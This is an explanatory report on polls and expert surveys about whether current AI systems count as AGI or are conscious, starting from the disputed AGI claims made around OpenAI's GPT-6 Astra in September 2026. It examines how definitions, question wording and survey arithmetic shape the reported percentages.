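# Surveys of experts and the public on whether current AI systems are AGI

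## What do surveys mean when they ask whether AI is already AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. Specialists disagree about the exact definition, and some doubt that one exists. Pollsters and researchers have nonetheless begun to ask the public and AI specialists whether existing systems are already AGI, which differs from asking them for a forecast. Interpreting the answers requires knowing what respondents could have taken the question to mean. Several possible meanings appeared within a few days during a public dispute in September 2026.

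### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the launch briefing its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report from the same briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and that he regarded it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim to AGI (Business Standard, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*).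 Days earlier the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly dismissed AGI as "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote without qualification on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived", and he credited Astra. He gave no definition. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) adds that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and had sold it the chips used to train the model. Huang had also said in March that AGI was here, and he defined it then as the ability to create a billion-dollar company (Roytburg, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, 2026). This was a modest standard. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, the company could rest on a briefly viral app and then die away, and Huang put the odds of 100,000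 such agents building Nvidia at zero. It is unclear from the September post whether he still had this definition in mind.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark behind much of the excitement, did not call Astra AGI. Its test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model in small game-like environments without instructions, all of which humans can solve. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness (the software through which a model plays), where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% on a second harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress but says the foundation is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the environments, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed-ended goals.

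Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the claims made for language models, took a similar view on launch day. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepted reports of a genuine advance, denied that success on ARC-AGI proves AGI, and expected plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. He was harsher about Huang. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his reply that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he was also sceptical of Brockman's claim.

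Huang's financial interest is a reason to treat his claim with caution, though it does not make him wrong. The lack of a definition is a more serious problem, because without one no observation could count against the claim.

### What people mean by the word

The term AGI became popular in the late 1990s and early 2000s among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. They wanted a name for the older goal of a broadly capable machine, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. That goal included physical tasks. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. A later test, often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, required a machine to enter a stranger's home and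 make a pot of coffee. As machines continued to struggle with physical objects, the common definitions narrowed, by Mitchell's account, first to cognitive tasks and later to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Someone who pictures a robot butler and tells a pollster that AGI does not exist may be using the older sense.

The most familiar definitions compare the machine with a person across all cognitive tasks. Roytburg cites a popular version, on which AGI matches or surpasses the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". He also cites a ten-point list by Marcus and Miles Brundage, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. The list includes mastering a new video game within hours, laughing at the right moments in a film, and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Almost no adults could write such a screenplay, though most can laugh at the right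 moments. A respondent who requires the best human performance in every field will therefore say no to a system that another respondent, thinking of an ordinary colleague, would call AGI. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that by the educated-adult standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He had asked GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it did, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

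OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard separates this into two requirements. The system must be capable across many kinds of work, and it must do the work without a person directing each step. Halperin's playlists would count against it on the second requirement. The definition doesn't specify whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages, and if a respondent includes physical work such as nursing and bricklaying, no model confined to a computer can meet it. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, an early 2026 reply to a *Nature* essay which held that AGI was already here, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued that definitions based on economic value or benchmark scores weaken a term that originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar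 situations.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which is closer to that original sense. By this definition, a skill the system already has is weak evidence of AGI unless we know how much practice it took to learn. ARC Prize measures efficiency by counting actions. It tested about 500 members of the public and compared Astra with the median number of actions among those who completed each level. On the more generous harness, Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels. But Business Standard reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow of many steps. Respondents could therefore reasonably say Astra is AGI if they are thinking of learning new games, or that it isn't if they are thinking of office work.

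Some people would reject any definition of AGI. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that general intelligence, "artificial or natural", does not exist. She argues that different problems require different abilities, and that these abilities can interfere with one another. Young children, for example, learn quickly but plan badly. A pollster who recorded her answer as "no" would learn nothing from it about how good she thinks AI is.

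### Levels instead of a yes or no

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Meredith Ringel Morris, proposed replacing the single threshold for AGI with a grid called "Levels of AGI". One axis is performance, which has six steps: No AI, Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. The other is generality, which classes a system as either narrow or general. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, would rank high on performance but count as narrow. The team classed early versions of ChatGPT and Gemini as general and Emerging. Scientific American describes the Emerging step as equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The team judged systems by what they could do, not how they did it.

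Those placements are now out of date, but the grid still explains how people can agree on what a system can do and disagree on whether to call it AGI. The full name of ChatGPT's level was "Emerging AGI", so someone who accepted the scale could say in 2023 that AGI already existed in its lowest form. Someone who reserved the term for systems at the Expert level would disagree, even if they accepted ChatGPT's place on the grid.

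The grid is harder to apply to a "jagged" system, one that is strong in some tasks and weak in others, such as Astra. Besides the 41.4% on AutomationBench, Business Standard lists 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, and 100% on a test of building software exploits. These percentages share no common scale, so averaging them would not yield a level. Even with a common scale, the level would depend on the rule for combining tasks. For example, a system might perform at Expert level on eight out of ten tasks and worse than an unskilled person on the other two. It would be Expert if the majority of tasks decided its level, but would not reach Emerging if the weakest task did. An average would put it at a level in between, which matches its performance on none of the ten tasks.

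Morris's team did not specify which tasks to test, how many a system must do to count as general, or how to set the human standard for comparison. Brockman seems to favour a rule based on the weakest tasks. Some months before Astra, he predicted in an interview reported by R&D World that AGI would still be jagged but that its "floor" would cover almost any intellectual task done on a computer. Survey respondents have to settle these questions on their own, usually in a few seconds.

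### Four questions that get mixed up

Press coverage of AGI tends to run together four questions. One is whether AI is AGI now, and Huang's post is an answer to it. Another is when AGI will come. Brockman was answering that in the R&D World interview when he put himself at "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years. (Surveys that ask for such forecasts often replace AGI with high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, meaning roughly machines that do every task better than human workers.)

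Whether present methods will lead to AGI is a question about a research programme. Gary Marcus addressed it in December 2025 by calling large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, a "dress rehearsal" for AGI. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports his view that these models will probably never bring the promised revolution, but that AGI could. The remaining question is whether AI is conscious, as when a pollster asks whether a chatbot can feel pain.

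The R&D World article is an example of this mixing. Its headline pairs OpenAI's "70% to AGI" with a prominent cognitive scientist who says "we're nowhere close", as if both had answered the same question. The scientist, Marcus, was speaking in an October 2025 lecture, before Brockman made the remark. Marcus doubts in the lecture that AGI is near, but much of his argument is against scaling, the idea that more data and computing power reliably produce smarter models. Someone could accept his argument against scaling and still expect AGI soon by another route.

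The questions are related, though. Anyone who believes that a current system is AGI must also believe that current methods were enough to produce it, and that its arrival is no longer something to forecast. But someone can have full confidence in current methods and still think they have not yet produced AGI. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked researchers about the prospects of current approaches, it therefore collected, at most, indirect evidence about what they think of current systems.

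Consciousness is less closely related to AGI. None of the definitions above mentions experience, and most people would say that a dog is conscious but does not have human-level intelligence. A respondent can think the same of a chatbot, or think that it has human-level intelligence but is not conscious.

### What a percentage in a poll can bear

Pollsters estimate what a country thinks by questioning a sample, a small group chosen to represent everyone. The sample never matches the population exactly, so pollsters weight it, which means they count some answers more than others. If people under 30 make up 20% of adults but only 10% of the sample, each of their answers counts double, and each older person's answer counts as slightly less than one. If 40% of the younger group and 15% of the older group think AGI exists, the raw result is 17.5% and the weighted result is 20%.

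The margin of error is how far a survey result is likely to be from the true population figure because of chance in who was sampled. For a simple random sample, at the usual 95% confidence level, it is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave the answer and n is the number of respondents. If 20% of 1,000 respondents give an answer, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/1,000), or about 0.025, so the pollster reports 20%, plus or minus 2.5 points. For a subgroup of 250 people with the same share, the margin doubles to about 5 points, and weighting usually widens it a little more.

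The margin-of-error formula covers only chance variation from random sampling, but many online polls use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who volunteered to take surveys. If these volunteers use chatbots more than the general public does, a larger sample will not remove the bias, and neither will weighting by age if enthusiasts are over-represented within every age group. People who decline to answer can bias a result in the same way. Careless answers can also distort it. If 10% of the public really believes that AGI exists and one respondent in twenty picks yes or no at random, the poll will show 12%. The most important error the margin leaves out is that respondents may understand "AGI" differently and so answer different questions.

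Researchers can measure part of that last error with a split-ballot experiment, which randomly assigns respondents to two or more versions of a question, such as one that explains AGI and one that does not. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the wording. Splitting the sample makes the estimates less precise, however. If 1,000 respondents are split into two halves and about 20% of each half say yes, the difference between the halves has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so a 3-point gap could easily be due to chance.

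## How many people say that human-level AI already exists?

In one national poll, 13% of adults said that AI had already reached or passed human intelligence, and in another, 58% did. The gap does not show that opinion changed, because the polls were taken in different years and asked different questions. Some asked about robots, others about AGI, and others about AI compared with the average person.

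### Robots before ChatGPT

In Britain, 21% of adults told YouGov that robots had already overtaken human intelligence. Another 38% thought robots eventually would, and 20% thought they never would. The poll appears to predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. YouGov's write-up gives self-checkouts, robot vacuum cleaners, Alexa and Siri as examples and doesn't mention chatbots.

No machine of that time came close to human ability across most cognitive tasks, but some respondents who said that robots are more intelligent than humans may have had a broad idea of what a robot is. When YouGov also asked people which technologies on a list counted as robots, 61% included automated machines such as driverless cars and robot vacuum cleaners, 49% included Alexa and Siri, 23% included devices like a GPS unit, and 22% included self-checkouts and cash machines. Someone who counts a satnav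 as a robot could mean only that it plans a route faster than any driver. Others may have been thinking of robots in films or research laboratories.

Careless answers probably explain only a small part of the 21%. YouGov also asked whether robots had developed enough emotional capacity to form relationships with humans, and 6% said they already had. People who click at random should choose "already" about as often on both questions, so they could account for at most about 6 of the 21 points. Most of the others presumably had some real belief about the intelligence of machines, even if it wasn't about AGI.

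If a fifth of adults said yes before modern chatbots existed, a fifth saying yes in 2023 is not evidence that the public had noticed something new. Showing that would require a higher share of yes answers to the same question in a later poll.

A YouGov series in the United States could show such a rise. Twice a year, it asks adults which of several statements they most agree with, including "Most robots have already developed higher levels of intelligence than humans". Two other statements put this in the future or rule it out, and respondents can also choose "None of these" or "Don't know". Our World in Data's *Robots smarter than humans now* (2026) lists eleven waves from 7 January 2021 to 31 December 2025, four of them before ChatGPT's release, with 1,001 to 1,085 respondents in each. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) describes the tracker as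 one of the few sources of long-running, comparable data on opinions of AI. The documentation of the series describes its design but does not give the percentages.

The wording would make any trend hard to interpret. The statement is about "most robots", so someone who thinks ChatGPT is cleverer than most people but a robot vacuum cleaner is not should reject it. Someone who doesn't regard a chatbot as a robot would have no reason to change their answer when ChatGPT appeared. The share choosing "already" could therefore stay flat while many people became convinced that AI had reached human level.

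YouGov asks about 2,000 British adults the same question in each wave, as its *How intelligent Brits think robots are* sets out. TruePublica's *How intelligent do Brits think robots are* (2023), a short news item, gave three of the results in October 2023, nearly a year after ChatGPT's release. Half of the public thought robots would develop higher intelligence in the future, 19% thought the opposite, and 18% did not know. If the British options are the same as the American ones, the remaining 13% includes both the people who said "already" and those who chose "None of these", so roughly 13% at most said "already". The earlier British figure was 21%, but the questions may have differed, and a second-hand summary is weak evidence of a fall. Still, these results give no sign that the arrival of chatbots led many more Britons to answer "already".

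### Asking about AGI by name

*What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023) reported an online survey of 2,052 US adults by the polling company Public First. The survey ran from 8 to 19 March 2023, and OpenAI released GPT-4 partway through. Public First asked when a human-level AGI would arrive, and respondents could answer that it already had. The share who gave that answer is 28% in the report's summary but 21% in its main text.

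The most likely explanation is that the higher figure leaves out people who answered "don't know". If a quarter of the sample had no opinion, 21% of everyone would be 28% of the rest (0.21 ÷ 0.75 = 0.28). The report has a similar mismatch on another question. The summary gives 19% as the share who saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction, while the main text gives 26%, explicitly counting only people who expressed an opinion. The ratio between the lower and higher figures is almost the same for both questions.

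A third discrepancy also fits. In the summary, the average respondent expects AGI between 2023 and 2029, but in the main text the median answer is 2030 to 2039. If 45% of the whole sample thought AGI would exist by 2029 and a quarter were undecided, that 45% would be 60% of those with an opinion, so their median would fall before 2030. Among all respondents, fewer than half would have expected AGI by then, so the median would fall in the following decade. Only the data tables could confirm this, but if it is right, 21% is the figure to compare with polls that keep "don't know" in the total.

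Public First also asked which animal was closest in intelligence to the most advanced AI. The most common answer after "don't know" was a human adult, at 29%, while 10% chose a dog, 2% a pig and 1% a sheep. People who chose a human adult did not necessarily think AI had reached human level, because a program that writes essays in English resembles an adult more than a sheep even if it is much less intelligent than the adult.

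Many respondents had an outdated picture of what AI could do. Only 54% thought that AI could play chess at a human level, more than 25 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Just 40% thought it could recognise handwriting as well as a person, and 38% thought it could write computer programs at a human level. A third of adults had used ChatGPT. Since nearly half of the public does not credit AI with human-level chess, which no specialist disputes, the public's answers about AGI are good evidence of what people believe but little evidence about AI itself.

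Public First asked what an AI would have to do to be as smart as a human, and respondents could choose more than one answer. The most common answer was holding a conversation (47%), followed by creativity (43%) and discovering a new scientific idea (40%). Another 12% thought an AI could never be as smart as a human. ChatGPT could already hold a conversation in March 2023, but at least 26% of the sample chose that test and did not say that AGI existed, since only 21% said it did (47 − 21 = 26). Some of them may have required creativity too, and some had probably never tried a chatbot. Others may not have connected the term "AGI" with being as smart as a human.

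The AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, a project of the Sentience Institute, a US research group, provides more evidence of trouble with the term. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three waves. The main survey ran in November and December 2021, with 1,232 US adults, and again in April and May 2023, with 1,169. A supplement with different questions ran between May and July 2023, with 1,099. The researchers recruited from several commercial panels, balanced each sample against census figures for age, gender, ethnicity, income and education, then weighted the results. They excluded anyone who had taken part in an earlier wave or failed an attention check. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

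In the supplement, respondents guessed how many years it would take to create the first AGI, the first human-level AI and the first artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). For each, they could enter a number, say that it had already happened or say that it never would, but they could not answer "not sure". Excluding those who said "never", the median was two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence.

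The paper gives these medians in its text and shows the rest of the distribution only in a chart, but the median for AGI implies that fewer than half of the people who gave a date or said "already" chose "already". The median was two years, and it would have been zero or close to it if half or more of them had chosen "already".

AGI usually means roughly the same thing as human-level AI, but the median date respondents gave for AGI was three years earlier than the one for human-level AI. Their median date for superintelligence was no later than the one for human-level AI. Anthis and colleagues defined "robots/AIs", "sentience" and "large language models", but not AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. Many people seem to have taken "artificial general intelligence" to mean something less than human-level AI, perhaps a general-purpose chatbot like those they had recently begun to use. If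 so, more people will say that AGI exists than that AI has reached human level.

### Comparing AI with people

Other questions compare AI with people without using the term AGI. From 14 to 18 March 2024, YouGov (2024) asked 1,073 US adult citizens how likely it was that AI "will eventually become more intelligent than people". The first option, "It already is", was chosen by 14%. Another 44% thought it very or somewhat likely, 23% thought it not very likely or not likely at all, and 18% were not sure. When YouGov (2025) repeated the question with 1,132 people from 5 to 7 March 2025, 13% chose "It already is".

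These shares are lower than Public First's, and there are at least two reasons to expect that. The question is about AI that is more intelligent than people, which is a higher bar than matching them. It is also about the future, so respondents who think AI has already passed us have to notice that one of the options says so.

YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* reports a survey of 1,110 US adult citizens, taken from 16 to 20 July 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In the survey, 33% said that AI could currently think better than the average person, 25% said about the same and 29% said worse. So 58% thought that AI was at least equal to the average person at thinking.

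There are good reasons not to treat this as a majority for AGI, even though it sounds like one for human-level AI. Thinking as well as the average person is a lower standard than matching people across most cognitive tasks, and the same respondents rated AI much lower on creativity than on factual knowledge. On questions that require factual knowledge, 44% rated AI above humans and 18% below. The figures were 33% and 28% for complex reasoning, and 25% and 37% for creativity.

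How people rate AI against humans depends on which humans the question names. More people rated AI above the average person than below, by 4 percentage points. The gap was 13 points when YouGov asked about Democrats and 15 points when it asked about Republicans. Those two groups make up a large part of the adult population, so it would be surprising if AI were well ahead of both but nearly level with the average person. YouGov attributes the pattern to partisanship, because supporters of each party rated the other side's intelligence much lower than their own. Similarly, 52% of respondents said AI was better at thinking than Donald Trump and 51% said it was better than Joe Biden, which probably reflects their views of the two men more than their views of AI.

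From 31 March to 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens how capable AI was at various activities, compared with people who do them professionally. Each respondent saw a random 15 of 22 activities. For four activities, more than half said that AI was at least as good as professionals: translating languages (67%), predicting the weather (56%), recommending content (55%) and creating software (54%). The share was below half for the other 18, including scientific research and diagnosing medical conditions (both 43%), driving (30%), surgery (27%) and judging court cases (20%).

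Professionals are a demanding standard, since a person can fall short of a surgeon or a judge and still have general intelligence. But the results suggest that most people, if they answered consistently, would not say AGI had arrived under the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires AI to outperform humans. AI did best on translation, where 47% said it was better than professionals. The figure was 34% for software and 12% for running a business.

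### Has the share followed AI's progress?

The table lists the results in date order. Quotation marks show a pollster's exact words, and the other questions are paraphrased. The last column gives the best-known systems of the time, mostly OpenAI's.

| Poll | Fieldwork and sample | Question | Result | Systems at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, Britain | Apparently before November 2022; British adults | Have robots overtaken human intelligence? | 21% already have | Voice assistants such as Alexa |
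| Dupont and colleagues, US | 8–19 March 2023; 2,052 adults | When will human-level AGI arrive? | 21% already has (28% in the summary) | ChatGPT; GPT-4 released during fieldwork |
| Anthis and colleagues, US | May–July 2023; 1,099 adults | "If you had to guess, how many years from now" will the first AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence arrive? | Medians of 2, 5 and 5 years | GPT-4 |
| YouGov tracker in TruePublica, Britain | Published October 2023; about 2,000 adults | Which statement about robots and human intelligence do you most agree with? | At most about 13% already (calculated) | GPT-4 |
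| YouGov, US | 14–18 March 2024; 1,073 adult citizens | How likely is it that AI "will eventually become more intelligent than people"? | 14% "It already is" | GPT-4 |
| YouGov, US | 5–7 March 2025; 1,132 adult citizens | Same as in 2024 | 13% "It already is" | o1, GPT-4.5 |
| YouGov, US | 31 March–2 April 2026; 1,099 adult citizens | How capable is AI now at 22 activities, compared with professionals? | At least equal: from 20% (judging court cases) to 67% (translation) | GPT-5 series |
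| YouGov, US | 16–20 July 2026; 1,110 adult citizens | Can AI currently think better or worse than the average person? | 33% better, 25% the same | GPT-5.6 |

Of the polls in the table, only the YouGov surveys of March 2024 and March 2025 asked identically worded questions, and the share saying "already" barely changed between them (14% and 13%). AI improved a good deal in that year. For example, OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering, which made large gains in mathematics and programming. With samples of this size, and allowing for YouGov's weighting, the difference between the two shares has a margin of error of about 4 points. The surveys therefore rule out a large rise, but could easily have missed a rise of 2 points.

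Public First also found little change in when people expect human-level AI. Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *What does the public think about AI?*, found that 55% of Americans expected AI to reach a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% a year earlier. Expectations held steady even as the share who had used ChatGPT several times rose from 20% to 35%, and the share who thought AI was developing faster than they had expected rose from 42% to 51%.

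The figure then rose from 13% in March 2025 to 33% in July 2026, but the question had changed. In 2025 respondents had to say that AI was more intelligent than people in general, and in 2026 they had only to say that it could think better than the average person. Americans were also using AI more. In YouGov's surveys, the share using it at least daily rose from 10% in March 2024 to 12% in March 2025 and 18% in spring 2026. Some of the 20-point difference may be a real change of opinion, but there is no way to tell how much.

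The spring 2026 survey gives reason to doubt that answers to such questions follow the technology closely. YouGov asked people about AI's abilities now, and then how capable it would be at each activity in ten years. The two sets of answers were very similar. For translation, 47% said that AI was better than professionals now and 45% said that it would be in ten years. The largest increase on any of the 22 activities was 9 points, for diagnosing medical conditions, from 22% to 31%. Some respondents may expect AI to stop improving, but it seems more likely that many were expressing a general attitude towards AI, favourable or unfavourable, whatever date they were asked about. A year of actual progress might therefore not change the results much either.

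People may also raise their standard for human-level AI as machines improve. Someone who named conversation as the mark of human intelligence in 2023 could use a chatbot every day by 2026, decide that conversation was the wrong test, and give pollsters the same answer despite having a higher opinion of AI. YouGov and Public First could check for this by asking the same respondents each year whether AI has reached human level and what it would need to do to get there.

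No pollster appears to have asked a national sample whether AGI exists since Astra's release. YouGov's daily question *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems that* (2026) covers a field in which AI has recently advanced, but it calls for a forecast. The July survey is the latest national result on whether human-level AI already exists, and its respondents had not seen the system that led Huang to announce that AGI had arrived.

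## How many people say that AI is already conscious, and is that the same belief?

In late 2024, 17% of American adults said that sentient AI already existed, close to the 21% who told Public First in March 2023 that AGI did. These are probably different beliefs, because when pollsters asked the same people both kinds of question, more of them said that AI had intelligence than said it had feelings.

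### The share who say yes

The 17% comes from the AIMS survey, whose researchers have asked since 2021 whether any "robots/AIs" that currently exist are sentient. They define sentience for respondents as "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering". The first three rows of the table come from *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024), and the last from *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026).

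| Fieldwork | US adults | Yes | No | Not sure | Systems at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2021 | 1,232 | 18% | 43% | 39% | Voice assistants, GPT-3 |
| April–May 2023 | 1,169 | 19% | 42% | 39% | ChatGPT, GPT-4 |
| May–July 2023 (supplement) | 1,099 | 20% | 43% | 37% | ChatGPT, GPT-4 |
| November–December 2024 | 1,099 | 17% | 45% | 38% | GPT-4o, o1-preview |

The Sentience Institute finished the first wave about a year before ChatGPT's release and some months before Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, made headlines by claiming that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Even then, nearly a fifth of the public said yes, similar to the fifth of Britons who had told YouGov that robots were already cleverer than people. With samples of this size, any two waves could differ by about 3 points by chance alone, so the series shows no sign of a rise or a fall. The answers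 seem to have stayed about the same over three years in which chatbots became household products.

The Sentience Institute ran the survey again in 2025, but its *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) gives no result for this question. The 2024 figure therefore doesn't measure how people see the much more capable systems of 2026.

Many of the people who said yes were not thinking of ChatGPT. When asked about ChatGPT by name in the 2023 supplement, only 10% of the same respondents called it sentient, while 53% said it was not. Anyone who thinks ChatGPT is sentient should also think that some existing AI is, so about half of the 20% must have been thinking of another machine, or of none in particular. The questionnaire may have encouraged this. Its definition of "robots/AIs" includes "virtual copies of human brains" and covers entities that "may exist now or in the future". A respondent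 who had just read that might well suppose that a laboratory had already built one.

The AIMS survey also asks whether AI could ever be sentient. In 2021, 35% said yes, 24% said no and 42% were not sure, and the 2024 answers were almost the same. If everyone who believes sentient AI already exists also said it is possible, about half of those who said yes believe it already exists. The quarter who rule it out have no reason to change their answer when a better model appears.

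### What AI researchers and the public think the chances are

A yes-or-no question doesn't measure how sure people are. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked for probabilities instead. In May 2024 they put the same questions to 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and to a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults.

They asked about "subjective experience", which they defined as "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view". This covers perceptions, such as seeing and hearing, and feelings, such as pleasure and pain. It is broader than the AIMS definition of sentience, because a machine that saw colours but never enjoyed or disliked anything would have subjective experience without being sentient.

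Each respondent saw one of two versions of the forecasting question. In the first, which was the only one to include the present, the researchers named a date and asked how likely it was that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by then. In the second, they named a probability and asked for the year.

| Probability that AI with subjective experience... | AI researchers: median (mean) | US public: median (mean) |
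|---|---|---|
| exists now (May 2024) | 1% (12%) | 5% (16%) |
| will exist by 2034 | 25% (34%) | 30% (36%) |
| will exist by 2100 | 70% (61%) | 60% (58%) |
| will never exist | 10% (29%) | 25% (37%) |

In the first row, half of the researchers put the chance at 1% or less, so the other half must have averaged about 24% to bring the mean up to 12%. Most AI researchers therefore thought that conscious AI was almost certainly not here yet, but a minority took the idea seriously.

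Dreksler and colleagues combined the answers to both versions and found no statistically significant difference between the median forecasts of the public and researchers. In the version that asked for years, both groups gave a median of 2030 for a 10% chance and 2050 for a 50% chance. That version did not allow the answer "never", which may have made the dates too early. The groups disagreed most clearly about whether such AI will ever exist, with the public more sceptical. The public was also more likely to agree that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience (41%, compared with 17% of researchers).

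On average, both groups described themselves as only "somewhat confident" in their forecasts. Both gave a median estimate of 60% for the likelihood that we could tell whether an AI system had subjective experience. For making that judgment, they most valued the help of technical AI researchers, neuroscientists and psychologists, and specialists in AI ethics. A survey of AI researchers thus covers one of the relevant kinds of expert, and there is no obvious reason to prefer their opinion to that of people who study consciousness in brains.

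The public's mean of 16% and the 17% in AIMS measure different things, so the first doesn't confirm the second. The AIMS figure is the share of people who say yes, while the 16% is an average of the probabilities people gave. If everyone thought the chance was 16%, the average would be 16% but hardly anybody would say yes.

### Why another study found two-thirds

In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) report the highest figure in this literature. About two-thirds of the people they surveyed attributed to ChatGPT some degree of phenomenal consciousness, meaning subjective experiences such as feelings and sensations. The sample was 300 people, according to the trends firm TrendWatching. The University of Waterloo titled its 2024 press release *Is AI conscious? Most people say yes*.

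Most people said something weaker than yes. They answered on a graded scale, and any answer above the minimum counted as attributing some consciousness. Suppose 100 people have beliefs ranging from 0 (certainly not conscious) to 100 (certainly conscious), with 33 people at 0, 50 between 1 and 50, and 17 above 50. On the graded scale, 67% attribute some consciousness to the machine. If the same people had to answer yes or no, and said yes only when they thought it more likely than not, 17% would say yes. Two surveys could therefore report 67% and 17% even if their respondents held the same beliefs.

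The real surveys fit this explanation fairly well. In the spring 2023 AIMS survey, 39% of people were not sure whether sentient AI exists, and 19% said it does. On a scale with no "not sure" option, the unsure people have to choose a point, and the minimum would express a certainty they don't have. Together the two groups make up 58%, about nine points short of two-thirds.

In that same wave, Anthis and colleagues also had people rate, from 0 to 100, how far current AI could experience emotions, and the average rating was about 37. Because no rating could exceed 100, at least 37% of people must have given one above zero. That is about twice the share in the same sample who said that sentient AI existed, and the true share above zero was probably a good deal higher.

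The same rule, counting any answer above zero, would also class at least half of AI researchers as believers. Their median probability that AI already had subjective experience in 2024 was 1%, so at least half gave an answer of 1% or more. But it would be strange to call them believers when the typical researcher thought this was very unlikely.

A low number on a graded scale is also hard to interpret because someone who chooses 20 out of 100 may think there is a small chance that ChatGPT has experiences like ours, or may be convinced that it has very faint experiences. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports the researchers' warning that non-experts don't understand phenomenal consciousness the way a psychologist or neuroscientist would.

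The graded scale is no worse than a yes-or-no question, as long as "some degree" isn't read as "yes". It records doubt that a yes-or-no question misses, and it can show patterns that a small number of yes answers could not. Colombatto and Fleming found that people attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT the more often they used it. Using a chatbot may persuade people that it has experiences, or people who already believe that may enjoy using it more, but the correlation doesn't show which.

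### Do people who believe in AGI also believe in conscious AI?

The most useful evidence is Public First's poll of March 2023, in which Dupont and colleagues asked the same people what would make an AI as smart as a human and what would make it conscious. Conversation and creativity were the top answers for intelligence. For consciousness, 58% chose experiencing emotions and 49% chose feeling pain. People evidently had different tests in mind, though part of the contrast may be because respondents could choose only from the options Public First listed.

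Their judgements of existing AI's intelligence and its capacity to feel differ even more. They most often named a human adult as the animal closest to advanced AI in intelligence, but only 8% thought that the most advanced AI could feel pain, compared with 66% for a goldfish and 60% for an ant.

In this sample, 21% believed that AGI existed and 8% believed that AI felt pain, so at least roughly 13% believed the first but not the second, even if everyone who believed that AI felt pain also believed that AGI existed. Most people who thought AGI had arrived therefore did not think AI felt pain. The results were similar in YouGov's older British poll on robots, where 21% said yes on intelligence and 6% on emotional capacity, so at least 15% accepted the first claim without the second.

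Pain and emotional capacity are narrower than consciousness, and some people may have thought that AI was conscious without having either. This arithmetic also can't show how many people hold the opposite combination, that AI is conscious but isn't AGI. That would require counting how many people gave each pair of answers to the two questions.

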